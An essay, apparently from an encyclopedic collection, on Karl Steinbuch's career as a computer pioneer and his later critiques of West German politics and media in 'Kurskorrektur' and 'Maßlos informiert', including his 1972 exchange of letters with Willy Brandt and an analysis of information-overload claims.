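# Karl Steinbuch's later critique of media and society: "Kurskorrektur", "Maßlos informiert" and "Die desinformierte Gesellschaft"

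## Steinbuch's earlier hopes for an informed society

Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) was a German communications engineer, an early builder of learning machines, and for several decades a widely read writer on technology and politics. In the 1960s he expected communications technology to make society more rational, an expectation reflected in the title of his 1966 book, *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society"). From the early 1970s he wrote mostly as a critic. In *Kurskorrektur* ("Course Correction", 1973) he attacked the direction of West German politics, and *Maßlos informiert* ("Informed Beyond Measure", 1978) dealt with people who receive more information than they can use. The title of *Die desinformierte Gesellschaft* ("The Disinformed Society", 1989) reverses that of his 1966 book.

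### The engineer

Steinbuch came from Cannstatt, near Stuttgart, where his father was a master baker. He studied physics, with long interruptions for military service, and took his doctorate in 1944 while on leave from the front. According to Klaus Biener's 1997 tribute in RZ-Mitteilungen, a computing centre's newsletter, Steinbuch headed laboratories and development at Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), a telecommunications firm in Stuttgart, between 1948 and 1958. In 1954 he decided to build with transistors instead of valves, which was an early and risky choice. The resulting ER 56 was, by Biener's account, the first fully transistorised digital computer in Europe.

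Another SEL machine automated the ordering system of the mail-order company Quelle, under the name "Informatik-System". In 1957 Steinbuch published an article titled "Informatik", a word he used to mean automatic information processing. Biener credits the word jointly to him and his colleague Helmut Gröttrup. About ten years later, German computer scientists adopted the word as the name of their subject, according to *Mitbegründer der Informatik* (2017), a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release for Steinbuch's hundredth birthday.

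KIT's predecessor, the technical university in Karlsruhe, gave Steinbuch a chair in 1958, when it did not yet own a computer. He stayed until 1980 and built his chair into an institute for information processing and transmission.

Steinbuch considered the Lernmatrix ("learning matrix"), an electrical circuit that imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex, his most important invention. In a learning phase, the operator fed it sets of features with their meanings, such as the features of a written character and the character they stood for. Afterwards, the circuit produced the right meaning when given the features, or the features when given the meaning.

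The historian Aumann (2007) traced the circuit's history through the Karlsruhe archives in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*. In August 1960 Steinbuch recommended it to an SEL director as a "magic wand" for learning processes, but admitted in the same letter that he could hardly name a current use. SEL stopped supporting its development in November 1961, though the company helped him obtain a patent in 1965. No other company took it on. By about 1970 his institute was simulating learning on ordinary computers and had stopped trying to build the matrix for practical use. The institute's research questions, above all in pattern recognition, had nevertheless come from the matrix. Steinbuch correctly predicted in 1960 that learning systems would matter greatly in the coming decades, but he misjudged the prospects of his own device.

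The ideas behind the device came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, using concepts such as feedback and information. Cyberneticians, as Aumann explains, ask only how a system functions, not what it consists of, so the same theory can cover a nerve and a relay. Steinbuch concluded from this that science could analyse human thinking as rationally as it analyses metabolism, the historian Seefried (2015) reports in *Zukünfte*, her history of Western research on the future. He made this argument to a general audience in *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man", 1961), which became a bestseller. During the 1960s he gradually did less research of his own and more writing, lecturing and broadcasting. By the middle of the decade, according to Seefried, he had lost touch with the field and did not follow its move from analogue to digital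 technology.

### "Die informierte Gesellschaft" (1966)

Most of the 1966 book concerns the history and the prospects of communications engineering. Its larger thesis comes in a passage which the communication scholar Michael Schmolke (1974), in *Informierte Welt*, quotes at length. Steinbuch there offers the "conjecture" (his word, and he apologises for any solemnity) that humanity stands at a decisive turning point. It is passing from an irrational, pre-scientific age into a rational, scientific one. He names four developments that push in this direction:

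- Psychoanalysts have discovered that the unconscious is open to rational analysis.
- Cyberneticians have discovered that one can explain mental processes without assuming anything beyond physics.
- Modern transport and communications bring different cultures face to face.
- Nuclear weapons make it politically necessary to dismantle ideologies.

Steinbuch used the word "ideologies" for ways of thinking typical of a group, left over from a time when people had little tested knowledge and lived by mystical interpretations. Seefried notes that he was thinking mainly of doctrines about the superiority of a people or a race, which in the atomic age could end in total destruction. In his view, the new age therefore required a new ethics that was fundamentally free of ideology.

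The four developments do not carry equal weight. The first two, if one accepts them, extend what science can explain, but a person may understand the sources of a prejudice and still keep it. Contact between cultures can harden convictions as easily as loosen them. The bomb gives people a reason to abandon ideologies, but that is poor evidence that they will. Steinbuch thought that values, too, should become more rational, even with the help of computers, but a computer can only work out the consequences of aims that someone has already chosen. Seefried goes further and finds ideological features in Steinbuch's own fixation on technology.

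He was much more specific about the technology. KIT credits the book with the idea of "information banks", which it compares to today's search engines. According to Seefried, his writings of the period describe banks that would collect data from large electronic stores and statistical offices, and that governments, administrators and ordinary citizens would consult over the telephone network. Teaching machines would break school subjects into small steps, test each pupil by multiple choice and do part of the teacher's work in elementary schools. Seefried objects that this treats knowledge as a series of right and wrong answers. That seems fair, because a citizen who can look up any statistic still has to decide which statistics matter and whom to believe when two of them conflict.

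Few readers in 1966 raised such points. Schmolke remembers the book as a quick bestseller, and the 1969 Rowohlt paperback of Steinbuch's *Die informierte Gesellschaft* is catalogued as the 31st to 40th thousand. Schmolke attributes this success partly to Steinbuch, a respected scientist who could write clearly, but more to West German readers, who were convinced of their country's success and had begun to think about what should come next. Politicians above all, but also young scientists, took the book as the programme of a new enlightenment inspired by cybernetics.

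Such a programme was particularly useful to politicians. Hahn (2006), in *Von Unsinn bis Untergang*, a dissertation on West German debates about growth and the future, describes "planning" and "rationality" as the basic words of the decade's talk about modernisation. Social Democrats and trade unionists especially hoped that scientific reasoning would help to overcome social conflict and produce consensus. Scholars of the mass media were similarly hopeful. The Dutch researcher Hendricus Johannes Prakke believed that society would benefit in any case if plentiful public information could flow freely. Schmolke sums up the attitude, with deliberate exaggeration, as a belief that the more information was available, the faster progress would be. New transistors, coaxial cables and satellites made plentiful information seem technically within reach, which made the expected social benefits more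 credible too.

Schmolke mentions "some scepticism" in the book's part on long-range forecasting, though he does not elaborate and considers it minor beside the general confidence. Seefried finds a sharper unease in Steinbuch's writings of these years. With the military use of atomic energy in mind, Steinbuch compared scientific and technical progress to a vehicle that was going ever faster and that nobody yet controlled. She reads the image partly as tactics, since alarm about uncontrolled progress helped him promote cybernetics as the way to steer it. But she also takes the fear seriously. Steinbuch had lived through the collapse of 1945 as a soldier, and he owed his rise and his sense of security to technology.

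### "Falsch programmiert" (1968)

*Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed"), published two years later, was angrier in tone. Its subtitle referred to the failure of German society "in the present and before the future". According to KIT, this bestseller made Steinbuch the country's best-known expert on information technology, if he wasn't already. Heyder's May 1968 review, *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, quotes much of the book's argument with page references.

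Steinbuch started from the complaints, common at the time, that West Germany was falling behind the United States in technology and that its education system was in a poor state. He attributed these problems to German intelligence being "wrongly programmed", not to a lack of money, organisation, diligence or intelligence. He blamed this on a tradition of thought that he called the *Hinterwelt*, the "world behind" this one, which had grown out of Romanticism and political reaction and had long served the monarchy and the church. He argued that it tempted people to waste their strength and hopes on something beyond reality and kept society from thinking seriously about its future. He also argued that it prevented rival ways of thinking from arising, because its adherents controlled education, publishing and appointments.

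He also accused many representatives of this philosophy of having shown no resistance to the Nazis and of having taught ways of thinking that led straight into National Socialism. He wrote that Germans had learned nothing from this and still tolerated the same minds.

Steinbuch thought that everything else depended on education, and that discussing alternatives was a waste of time as long as the *Hinterwelt* kept its monopoly there. In his view, schools drilled pupils for situations that somebody had already thought through, but in the future they would have to act sensibly in situations nobody could foresee. He wanted teaching built on logic, semantics and cybernetics. In the same book he contrasted the "two cultures" of humanities scholars who were almost proud of knowing nothing about technology and young engineers who worked in inadequate conditions. Hahn adds that Steinbuch saw the damage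 most clearly in aerospace and computing.

Some of this is an engineer's contempt for everyone else. But he also conceded that rationalism cannot comfort anybody or replace faith, and he thought believers and unbelievers alike should worry about a society that gave up Christianity entirely. He was now a little more definite about ethics as well. Any future system of values had to serve human life, do justice to the facts and be possible to introduce through a historical process. He sensibly expected these demands to meet little opposition because they were so abstract, and trouble to begin once someone made them concrete. The new ethics of 1966 had therefore hardly developed further.

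Steinbuch's politics in the book were left-wing. He declared himself for democratic socialism and wanted raw materials, energy sources and the means of communication to come under social control, gradually and without revolution. He argued that everyone has a right to take part in decisions because everyone suffers from wrong ones. His model was a "cybernetic state" that would run its functions as rationally as possible and serve only aims that people had consciously chosen. Heyder approved of nearly all of it and recommended "the courageous cyberneticist" as a helmsman whose course was broadly right.

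### A futurologist close to power

By then Steinbuch was considered one of the country's leading futurologists. Futurology was the attempt, popular in the 1960s, to study possible futures systematically and plan for them. The political scientist Ossip K. Flechtheim had coined the word in 1943 while in exile in the United States. Seefried groups Steinbuch with the American strategist Herman Kahn, among those who modelled their work on the natural sciences and trusted in factual forecasts. Flechtheim and the writer Robert Jungk led an opposing camp, which studied the future in order to criticise present society and work towards a better one.

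Steinbuch at first limited the subject to work that reached reliable or probable statements by tested methods, particularly mathematical ones, and excluded setting goals. He ranked the computer's ability to connect facts above every other tool. Yet Seefried observes that Steinbuch did not use computer simulation for his own predictions. He extended existing trends, such as the growth of computer memory. In 1968 he changed his position and called for concrete social utopias and research into desirable futures, which brought him closer to Jungk, at least in words.

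Steinbuch's critics called him technocratic, meaning that he treated political questions as problems for experts to solve and steer. He rejected the label and contrasted his cybernetic state with the "technical state" of the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, insisting that human beings must set the goals and not give way to supposed technical necessities. This answers only part of the charge, because even if all citizens help to choose the aims, the experts who perfect the functions keep a great deal of power, and Steinbuch's formula puts no obvious limit on it.

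In November 1969 Steinbuch chaired an international congress in Munich called Systems 69, which did not help his case. Students from Berlin came with a manifesto demanding that futurologists criticise society and help people shape their own surroundings. Hecklers interrupted the students' speakers, and Steinbuch finally asked for one speaker's microphone to be switched off. Hahn quotes Heyder's verdict that the event was a meeting "of technocrats for technocrats". Heyder, who had praised Steinbuch as a helmsman eighteen months before, called the choice of him as chairman a macabre joke.

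Steinbuch's relations with the Social Democrats were rather better. The party presented itself as the force of reform, with education, participation and a "second industrial revolution" among its themes. In 1968 and 1969 Steinbuch moved towards it and spoke at a conference of its Bavarian branch. Seefried suspects that much of this was adaptation. His appeals for participation and critical thinking fall mainly in these two years, and they fitted poorly with his insistence on sober, quantifying analysis by far-sighted scientists. She considers him a technocratic conservative even in the 1960s, because he welcomed technical progress and held to conservative values. KIT's archivist, Klaus Nippert, likewise says that Steinbuch thought little of participatory structures and understood politics as "central steering", a common idea at the time. However, the passages on shared decisions in *Falsch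 programmiert* suggest that he did value participation. The timing Seefried describes makes opportunism plausible, but the record would look much the same if he had been sincerely carried along by the mood of 1968.

Steinbuch's ideas found support across a broad political spectrum. After the federal election of 1969, he was mentioned as a possible minister of education and science in the cabinet of the new Social Democratic chancellor, Willy Brandt. He was not appointed, and Seefried suggests that this may have contributed to his public break with the party.

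## "Kurskorrektur" (1973) and the break with the political left

Steinbuch was still advising the Social Democrats (SPD) in 1971, after the ministry had gone to someone else. According to KIT-Archiv, which holds his papers, he advised a working group on research policy under the party's national executive. In 1972 he went over to the Christian Democrats (CDU), the main opposition party. Given that delay, disappointment over the ministry can be at most part of the explanation. The archive describes him only as sympathising with the SPD, so he may never have been a member.

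Planning was still one of Steinbuch's subjects eleven weeks before he wrote to the chancellor. His *Manuskripte 1970/71*, a folder in the same archive, contains a lecture of 17 November 1971 for the publisher Burda, entitled "Plea for a Rational Planning of the Future".

### The letters to Willy Brandt

In January 1972 the novelist Heinrich Böll asked in *Der Spiegel* for understanding for the Baader-Meinhof group, West Germany's left-wing terrorists, setting off a furious public argument. Hans Leussink, the minister of education and science, resigned the same month. On 28 January Chancellor Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed to keep active opponents of the constitution out of public service. Steinbuch dated his open letter 31 January. Wolther von Kieseritzky quotes its main passages in the notes to *Mehr Demokratie wagen* (2001), an edition of Brandt's papers on domestic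 policy.

Steinbuch still defended the government's reforms but complained that Brandt was overlooking a "psychosocial poisoning" of society. He said people were denigrating proven forms of behaviour, and he listed the performance principle (the idea that rewards should follow achievement), a sense of responsibility, abstinence from drugs and working political structures. The political system had a secure parliamentary majority on the surface, he wrote, but ideology was hollowing it out, and in a crisis it would probably collapse "like a house of cards". He thought a large share of young people followed revolutionary slogans, and he called them an army of fanatics that would wait while the system functioned and strike when it faltered. He also suspected groups inside the SPD of being on a long march to power, and thought their loyalty to the constitution was probably camouflage.

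KIT-Archiv sums up what Steinbuch wanted from Brandt as more rule of law and more reason at the universities. Brandt's reply shows that Steinbuch saw society's key positions mainly in university committees and editorial offices. He also blamed politicians, who in his view let everything slide and thought too little about the principles and future of their society. He thought reforms had been held up too long and for bad reasons, and that young people who were offered no direction would look for one elsewhere. He therefore asked politicians to set an example and give the young something to aim at.

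This view has a serious argument behind it. A parliamentary majority cannot protect a constitution that citizens no longer believe in, as the end of the Weimar Republic showed. The beliefs of teachers and journalists may also change long before the change affects who governs. If so, a politician who waits for the damage to appear in election results will notice it too late.

Steinbuch's claim that there is an army of revolutionaries is very hard to test. If its members keep quiet while the system works, a calm university is no evidence against the claim, and a disrupted one supports it. His list of endangered virtues also mixes economic principles with constitutional ones. A student who thinks that pay should not depend on achievement is attacking an economic principle, which is not the same as attacking the constitution.

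Brandt answered on 4 March. He thanked Steinbuch for his frankness and took his worries about the universities seriously, but agreed with his analysis "only in a few points". He thought Steinbuch exaggerated and generalised from individual problems, just like the radicals Steinbuch criticised. He argued that the parliamentary system had proved itself in crises since 1949 and would survive worse ones than anybody could reasonably expect. Brandt added governments, parliaments, the civil service, the courts, trade unions and companies to Steinbuch's list of key positions, and wrote that nobody could call these infiltrated.

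He called Steinbuch's picture of the young a gross misjudgement. He thought most of them wanted reform and were open to politics, and that all but a fairly small number of fanatics would stand by democracy in a crisis. He conceded more on the universities, condemning the radical groups that disrupted teaching and declaring his unconditional support for the freedom to teach and learn. But he pointed out that some universities, and most faculties at the others, were working undisturbed. He even credited the impatience of the young with helping to renew rigid institutions.

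Steinbuch saw a danger that reform had so far failed to meet, but Brandt thought reform was itself the protection against it. He wanted secondary and higher education to be open to able and willing pupils from every class, and he wanted parents, teachers and pupils to share responsibility for their schools. He also cited the decision of 28 January as proof of firmness and wrote that the SPD was neither gullible nor faint-hearted.

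Brandt's reply deals well with exaggeration but less well with infiltration. The stronger version of Steinbuch's argument concerns who would staff the courts and the civil service twenty years later, and their state in 1972 is weak evidence of that. Brandt gave no figures for the universities or for the opinions of the young, and wrote only that he was sure. The two men were closer on the performance principle than they appear in the letters. In June 1972 Brandt told a meeting of Nobel laureates in Lindau that the country needed achievement to master its future tasks.

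A political crisis came within weeks. Members of parliament had been leaving the governing parties, and by late April Brandt had lost his majority. The opposition tried to replace him through a vote of no confidence on 27 April but failed, and in November he won an early election. The majority that Steinbuch had called secure was therefore fragile, but the political system survived its loss. Its survival counts against him, though not decisively, because parliamentary deadlock is a milder test than economic collapse or widespread violence.

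Steinbuch wrote again on 10 May, in the middle of this crisis, and Brandt replied on 23 May. All four letters appeared later that year in *Die humane Gesellschaft* ("The Humane Society"), a book by Steinbuch, Glotz and colleagues. Steinbuch's second letter takes up seven pages of the book, and Brandt's reply takes up two.

KIT-Archiv also dates an open letter from Steinbuch to Chancellor Brandt to 1969, but this is doubtful. Brandt became chancellor only in October of that year, after an election campaign in which Steinbuch had supported the SPD. *Die humane Gesellschaft* reprints no letter from 1969, and Kieseritzky, who lists both exchanges of 1972, mentions none. Steinbuch could have written it in the last weeks of the year, but without a text or a newspaper date it is safer to date the start of the public quarrel to January 1972.

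Many daily newspapers printed his open letters, and Kieseritzky reports an intense debate in the press and in readers' letters. Steinbuch kept a lot of mail from the public, and KIT-Archiv describes the comments on his writing as ranging from approving to hostile. At his own university, the letters led to a dispute over whether and how professors should engage in politics, because Steinbuch wanted less political agitation on campus but was now the best-known political campaigner among the Karlsruhe professors.

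### A debate with Social Democrats

Steinbuch changed parties in 1972 but went on arguing with his former allies. *Die humane Gesellschaft*, which Klaus Lubkoll and Kurt Naumann edited for the Stuttgart publisher Seewald, brought him together with several of them. His essay gave the book its title and subtitle, "Beyond Capitalism and Communism".

Peter Glotz, a young SPD politician and communication scholar, followed him with a talk called "Overcoming the System?" The title added a question mark to a slogan of those on the left who wanted more than reforms. The audience then discussed both talks together. Another Social Democrat, the political scientist Richard Löwenthal, contributed a piece on securing freedom.

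The longest part of the book is a panel discussion of more than forty pages on a "third way" to a humane society. The panel included Steinbuch, Glotz, Werner Maihofer, a legal philosopher from the Free Democrats, the SPD's coalition partner, and Eberhard Stammler, a Protestant theologian and journalist. Stammler had joined the CDU in 1958 and left it in 1972, the year Steinbuch went over to the CDU. People who worried about the same questions could evidently still move easily between the two camps, in either direction.

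### The book of 1973

Steinbuch's *Kurskorrektur* (1973) came out with the same publisher a few months after Brandt's election victory. The book is short, with its bibliography on pages 165 to 167. KIT-Archiv describes it in one sentence, as directed against views of the political left. A fuller account of the thinking behind it has to start from the January letter, written a year earlier. The letter shows the worries Steinbuch brought to the book, though not necessarily the remedies he proposed there.

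In *Falsch programmiert*, Steinbuch had blamed the *Hinterwelt* and its hold on education and publishing. In 1972 he again saw the danger in universities and editorial offices, but now it came from revolutionaries. He still believed that a minority with bad ideas could lead a whole country astray by occupying such places.

This makes the break look less abrupt than the change of party suggests. But both versions share a weakness. Steinbuch attributed a broad change in opinion to the people who were in a position to spread it, which leaves little room for the possibility that some of the students' complaints were justified. Brandt's remark about rigid institutions was fair, and Steinbuch, who had himself criticized German education, was in a good position to accept it.

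The remedies Steinbuch proposed in the letter were also fairly modest compared with the danger he described. Better conduct by politicians and more reason in lecture halls would hardly stop revolutionaries who were waiting to bring down the state, and if these measures were enough, the situation was probably closer to Brandt's description. Steinbuch could have answered that the measures had to come early, while most of the young were still open to persuasion. That would be a reasonable argument for acting soon, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large part of them already formed an army.

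How much room he left for technology, planning and growth is harder to establish. A library record lists the fourth edition of *Kurskorrektur* under forecasting, social ethics, quality of life and futurology, so he had not entirely given up writing about the future in favour of party politics. "Quality of life" was also a politically contested phrase at the time, since the SPD had used it as a heading in its 1972 election programme. At Lindau, Brandt had rejected zero growth but wanted to restrain some kinds of production and expand others, with less harm to the environment.

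Steinbuch spoke on the same subject two years after the book. His *Eigenes 10*, a folder of manuscripts from 1975 and 1976, includes a paper on "false" conclusions for social policy from limited growth, and another called "Living with Technology". The first title shows that he thought some people were drawing the wrong lessons from the limits to growth, but not whether he accepted those limits or had already made the point in *Kurskorrektur*.

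KIT-Archiv's *Vorstellung des Buches "Kurskorrektur"* (1973), a set of photographs from the book's presentation on 1 February, shows Steinbuch in conversation with Ludwig Erhard. Erhard had been the CDU's economics minister and then chancellor until 1966, and West Germans knew him as the father of the social market economy. Even in the recession that helped to end his chancellorship, he had not wanted the state to intervene in the economy, whereas Steinbuch's socialist proposals of 1968 had leaned towards intervention. Erhard's presence was a clear public sign of where Steinbuch now found support, though it does not prove that Steinbuch had adopted Erhard's economics.

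*Kurskorrektur* spread quickly, and its first and seventh editions are both dated 1973. The fifth was a special edition for political education and was not for sale, so the number of editions reflects support for distributing the book as well as ordinary demand. The large paperback house dtv published its own edition in 1974, which suggests that it expected ordinary buyers too. There was also an audio cassette.

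Steinbuch soon had a role in his new party, the Christian Democrats (CDU). In September 1974 he wrote a piece on the party's prospects, and a year later he prepared a keynote paper, "From Ideology to Reality", for a CDU conference. He also found readers outside party politics. In 1975 and 1976, three medical journals printed his article on the country's ideological situation. One of them, a magazine for doctors in the public health insurance system, also published another of his talks, "The Poisoned Society", which ran to twenty pages.

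## "Maßlos informiert" (1978): too much information for human minds

In October 1975 Steinbuch gave the ceremonial lecture at a doctors' training conference in Regensburg, published as *Die Komplexität unserer Welt und die Informationstechnik* (1975) ("The Complexity of Our World and Information Technology").

Steinbuch's interest in overload went back at least to October 1971, when he wrote a paper called "Is the Consumer Overtaxed by the Media?" for a society of communication researchers. Seven weeks later he sent off an article on the future of information banks, one of the great hopes of his 1966 book. He was evidently still interested in the technology when he began to ask whether people could cope with the information it delivered.

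In 1974 Steinbuch contributed *Zukünftige Informationstechniken* ("Future Information Technologies") to the proceedings of a media symposium. In May of that year he spoke on "Communication and Politics" at a Munich congress on press freedom held by the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Schmolke cites this lecture as a sign that Steinbuch had become more sceptical since 1966. Steinbuch's *Eigenes 11*, a folder of manuscripts from 1975 and 1976, includes papers on databases, on communication and society, and on the new problems that came with new communication technologies.

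The Munich and Berlin publisher Herbig published *Maßlos informiert*, a 346-page book with diagrams, in 1978. Goldmann published a paperback a year later.

### Two claims in one title

The ten chapters of Steinbuch's *Maßlos informiert* begin with the nature of information and go on to the media, computers, human consciousness, social life, production, history and politics. The table of contents shows his subjects and tone but not his reasons. Its headings are often fierce. One refers to the "scandal" of current information production, another to "manufactured unreason", and three more to the destruction of experience, of communication and of the foundations of liberal coexistence. The last chapter's headings are calmer and cover "left" errors, "right" gloom and the hope for a liberal future. One library catalogue classes the book as a collection of essays, so the chapters may not form a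 single argument.

Steinbuch used the term *informationelle Unzulänglichkeit* (informational inadequacy) for the limits of what a human being can take in and process. Two section headings contain the term, and one of them pairs it with the growing complexity of the world. These two sections take up about nine pages, compared with 32 for the chapter on the media.

The subtitle is *Die Enteignung unseres Denkens*, "The Expropriation of Our Thinking". *Enteignung* is the German legal word for taking away somebody's property, so it implies that someone does the taking. The title and subtitle therefore make different claims. The title means that people receive more information than they can use. The subtitle would be true only if others, such as those who select and present the news, had gained control over what people think. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if a country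 had only one short newspaper, its readers would not be overloaded, but its editor would have great power over what they think.

### What a bit measures

The book has eleven pages on how to measure information. In communications engineering the usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The result of a fair coin toss contains one bit. If a ring is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will find it, so its location contains three bits of information. In general, picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits.

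When the possibilities are not equally likely, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so surprising messages carry more information. If it rains on one day in eight, the news that it rained carries three bits, and the news that it stayed dry only about 0.19. A daily report of whether it rained carries about 0.54 bits on average.

This measure is useful to someone designing a telephone network, who has to know how much a line can carry but not what people say on it. Because it ignores meaning, it is a poor guide to how well informed people are. A false report can contain as many bits as a true one, and the news that war has broken out fits into a few words. Showing that people receive too many bits would therefore not show that they know too little or know the wrong things.

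### Limited minds and a growing supply

Good modern evidence supports the idea that human capacity is small. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2025) put the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, enough to choose one of 1,024 equally likely options every second. Even an old computer is far faster. But their figure measures how fast people act, so it does not show how much news a citizen needs or at what point more of it does harm.

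Schmolke quotes a rule of thumb from the 1960s that the volume of information doubles about every ten years. If human capacity stays the same, the share that one person can take in halves about every ten years, but the amount need not fall. Someone who reads one newspaper every morning is no worse informed when a second one is published.

So a growing supply of information does harm only if something else is also true. People may need to know more than before because the world has become more complicated, choosing what to take in may use up attention they need for understanding, or they may be unable to tell good information from bad.

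The demands on readers clearly rose in science. Schmolke reports a calculation that in 1879, a physiologist reading 30 pages an hour for eight hours a day needed 37 days and four hours to read a year's journals. By 1930 this took more than a year, and by 1940 more than two. Physiologists are supposed to know their field, but by 1940 no amount of diligence was enough. Physiology continued because researchers specialised and relied on colleagues to tell them what mattered in the rest of the subject. This spared them the overload but made them dependent on those colleagues.

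The sociologist Helmut Schelsky made a similar point about politics in a passage quoted by Schmolke. As a politically interested professor, he managed four daily newspapers and at most an hour of radio or television a day. Any more would have made following public debate a part-time job. He asked what one could then expect of an ordinary citizen. This is a good argument against any theory of democracy in which voters weigh the whole public debate for themselves. It is weaker against a theory in which they judge a few important questions and rely on parties, friends and newspapers for the rest.

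### The broadcasting figures of 1972

Schmolke's figures allow a comparison of broadcasting supply and media use in West Germany. In 1972 the ARD, the association of the nine regional public broadcasters, transmitted 20.02 years of radio and 1.28 years of television, a total of 21.3 years of programmes, or about 511 hours a day. In 1970 the average person spent 3 hours and 34 minutes a day on the media. The ARD's daily output in 1972 was therefore roughly 143 times the average person's daily media use in 1970.

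The ratio is inflated. Schmolke notes that the stations took over programmes from one another and sometimes repeated them, so the total counts some material more than once. He also includes entertainment under "information", so a dance band counts as much as a news bulletin. The divisor, 3 hours and 34 minutes, includes about half an hour of newspaper reading.

Most importantly, nobody could ordinarily choose from all nine stations. Each produced three radio programmes, which works out at about 53 hours a day. Adding the first television channel, one of the five regional channels and ZDF, the separate second channel, gives a household about 73 hours a day to choose from. This assumes that the ARD's television channels were on the air for about equally long. The ratio of the offer to the time available then falls from 143 to about 20. Schmolke's own estimate was even lower, at five or ten.

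Even at a ratio of 20, everyone had to leave out nearly everything, but this does not show that anyone suffered from it, any more than a public library harms readers by owning more books than they can finish.

The ARD's radio output grew by 53 per cent between 1963 and 1972, while the time people spent on the media grew by only 14 per cent between 1964 and 1970. Television viewing rose by 43 minutes a day in those six years, but total media use rose by only 26, so radio and newspapers together must have lost 17. Newspaper reading had been almost constant for years, so most of the loss fell on radio. The stations were producing much more radio for people who listened less. People seem to have been ignoring what they did not want rather than being overwhelmed by it.

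### Choosing as a defence

By the 1970s, researchers had established that audiences are selective about media. According to Schmolke, people are selective especially when they want to protect their inner balance and avoid whatever conflicts with their views. He thought many of his contemporaries got by with one daily paper, a light magazine and two television channels, and often switched on the radio only by chance.

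Schmolke doubted that this defence would last. He feared that people who shielded themselves from a growing supply might eventually become dulled to it. He also pointed to American cable television, where existing systems offered about 12 channels and future ones would have up to 40. The number of choices would grow faster than people's ability to choose among them.

People's ability to select information is still a strong objection to the claim about quantity. If a few habits let people deal with twenty times too much information, forty times too much need not be a disaster. Steinbuch could have answered that people can cope without being well informed. Someone who reads only what he agrees with may feel comfortable but know very little about the country he votes in.

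That answer weakens the claim about power. People who filter out whatever disturbs them are hard to manipulate, at least against their existing opinions. A critic cannot easily argue both that audiences are too stubborn to learn and that editors can make them believe anything.

We can learn how people experience all this only by asking them, not by counting hours. Schulz and Volk (2023) took up that question for Switzerland in *Zwischen Wertschätzung und Überlastung* ("Between Appreciation and Overload"). Their title is a useful correction to Steinbuch's, since the same person may be glad of a rich supply of information and also tired of it.

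### The power of those who select

Audiences can choose only from what reaches them. The German press agency dpa received 450,000 to 500,000 words a day in the early 1970s and passed on 40,000 to 45,000, about nine per cent. Editors at newspapers and radio stations then cut the material again. Communication researchers call the people who make these decisions gatekeepers.

Schmolke's account of gatekeepers gives the claim about power some support. There were no reliable standards for selecting news fairly, and journalists received no special training in it. Fewer independent newspaper offices were making the selection, while total daily circulation rose from 17.65 million in 1971 to 18.5 million in 1973. Few readers could know what had been left out.

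But Schmolke also reports that gatekeepers' decisions depended partly on things other than the content of the news, such as time pressure and the way a newspaper was run. They also took some account of what their audiences wanted. An editor who drops a story because the page is full influences what people read without manipulating anybody. Such influence would amount to rule over opinion only if most editors leaned the same way, people had no other sources to correct them, and opinions changed as a result.

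The last condition was especially hard to establish. In *Wirkungen der Massenkommunikation*, a survey of research on the effects of mass communication, Koszyk (1972) wrote that the field still lacked a comprehensive theory. In a well-known psychology experiment, people compared the lengths of lines in a group whose other members had secretly agreed to give a wrong answer, and many went along with the group despite what they could see. Media that made one opinion look like everybody's might have a similar effect. But a result from a few minutes in a laboratory may not hold over years of newspapers, family arguments and elections.

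### Manipulation or disagreement

Accusations of manipulation were already common when Steinbuch wrote. Schmolke recalls that the idea of "manipulation by the mass media" had dominated popular and political debate from the end of the 1960s. Groups that compete for public support tend to call their own persuasion "information" and their opponents' "manipulation", so the accusation alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

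Steinbuch headed one section "Media policy is power politics". His opponents could have said the same of his new party. In 1974 the Social Democrats' press service, Sozialdemokratischer Pressedienst, ran a headline calling "media policy" a CDU and CSU code word for putting on pressure. According to Boventer's *Moralisieren ist kein Informationsersatz* ("Moralising Is No Substitute for Information"), the Cologne sociologist Erwin Scheuch thought that "critical" journalists saw themselves as the embodiment of objectivity and had taken on the role of priests. He may have been partly right, but readers can easily recognise a journalist who preaches openly and skip the article.

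To show manipulation, a critic has to find something journalists did to deceive people or hide relevant facts from them. A researcher could compare the 450,000 words that reached the agency on a given day with the 40,000 it sent out, and look for important facts that editors had dropped because they embarrassed a favoured cause. Repeating the test over many days, with stories that hurt each side, would show whether there was a pattern.

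Steinbuch made a different complaint to Brandt in 1972, about who occupied the editorial offices. Even if he was right about the journalists' politics, that would show only that they had a motive for slanting the news, not that they had done it. Judging by the letters, his case is closer to disagreement with journalists than to proof of manipulation. The book may have gone further, as its headings suggest.

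Steinbuch's own access to the media counts somewhat against the claim that editors kept opinions like his from the public. Between November 1975 and June 1976 he wrote two pieces for ZDF and one for Saarland radio, as well as articles for the Sunday tabloid *Bild am Sonntag*, the business daily *Handelsblatt* and the television magazine *Hörzu*. But as a famous professor he was not a typical conservative, and a few guest articles do not make a newsroom politically balanced.

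### Computers, circles and remedies

*Maßlos informiert* has four pages on the limits of computers and nine on computers and politics. Steinbuch had already used the title of the longer section, "Computer und Politik", for a typescript found among his letters to the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, which end in December 1972. He used it again for a 1978 article in a data-processing trade journal, though his argument may have changed between the three texts. Biener's tribute in RZ-Mitteilungen mentions Steinbuch's concern about an excessively informed society alongside Zuse's repeated warnings against the thoughtless misuse of computers.

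Like the computer-assisted values of 1966, a computer that chose the news would depend on aims that somebody had already set. That person would have much the same power as an editor but would be less visible.

The chapter on politics also contains a "four-circle model of political communication" (pages 294 to 297), between a section on "informational alienation" and one on responsibility and criticism. The model's content is unclear from its name, because *Kreis* can mean a circle, a circuit or a group of people. The four circles could have been feedback loops, as one might expect from a cyberneticist, or four sets of participants.

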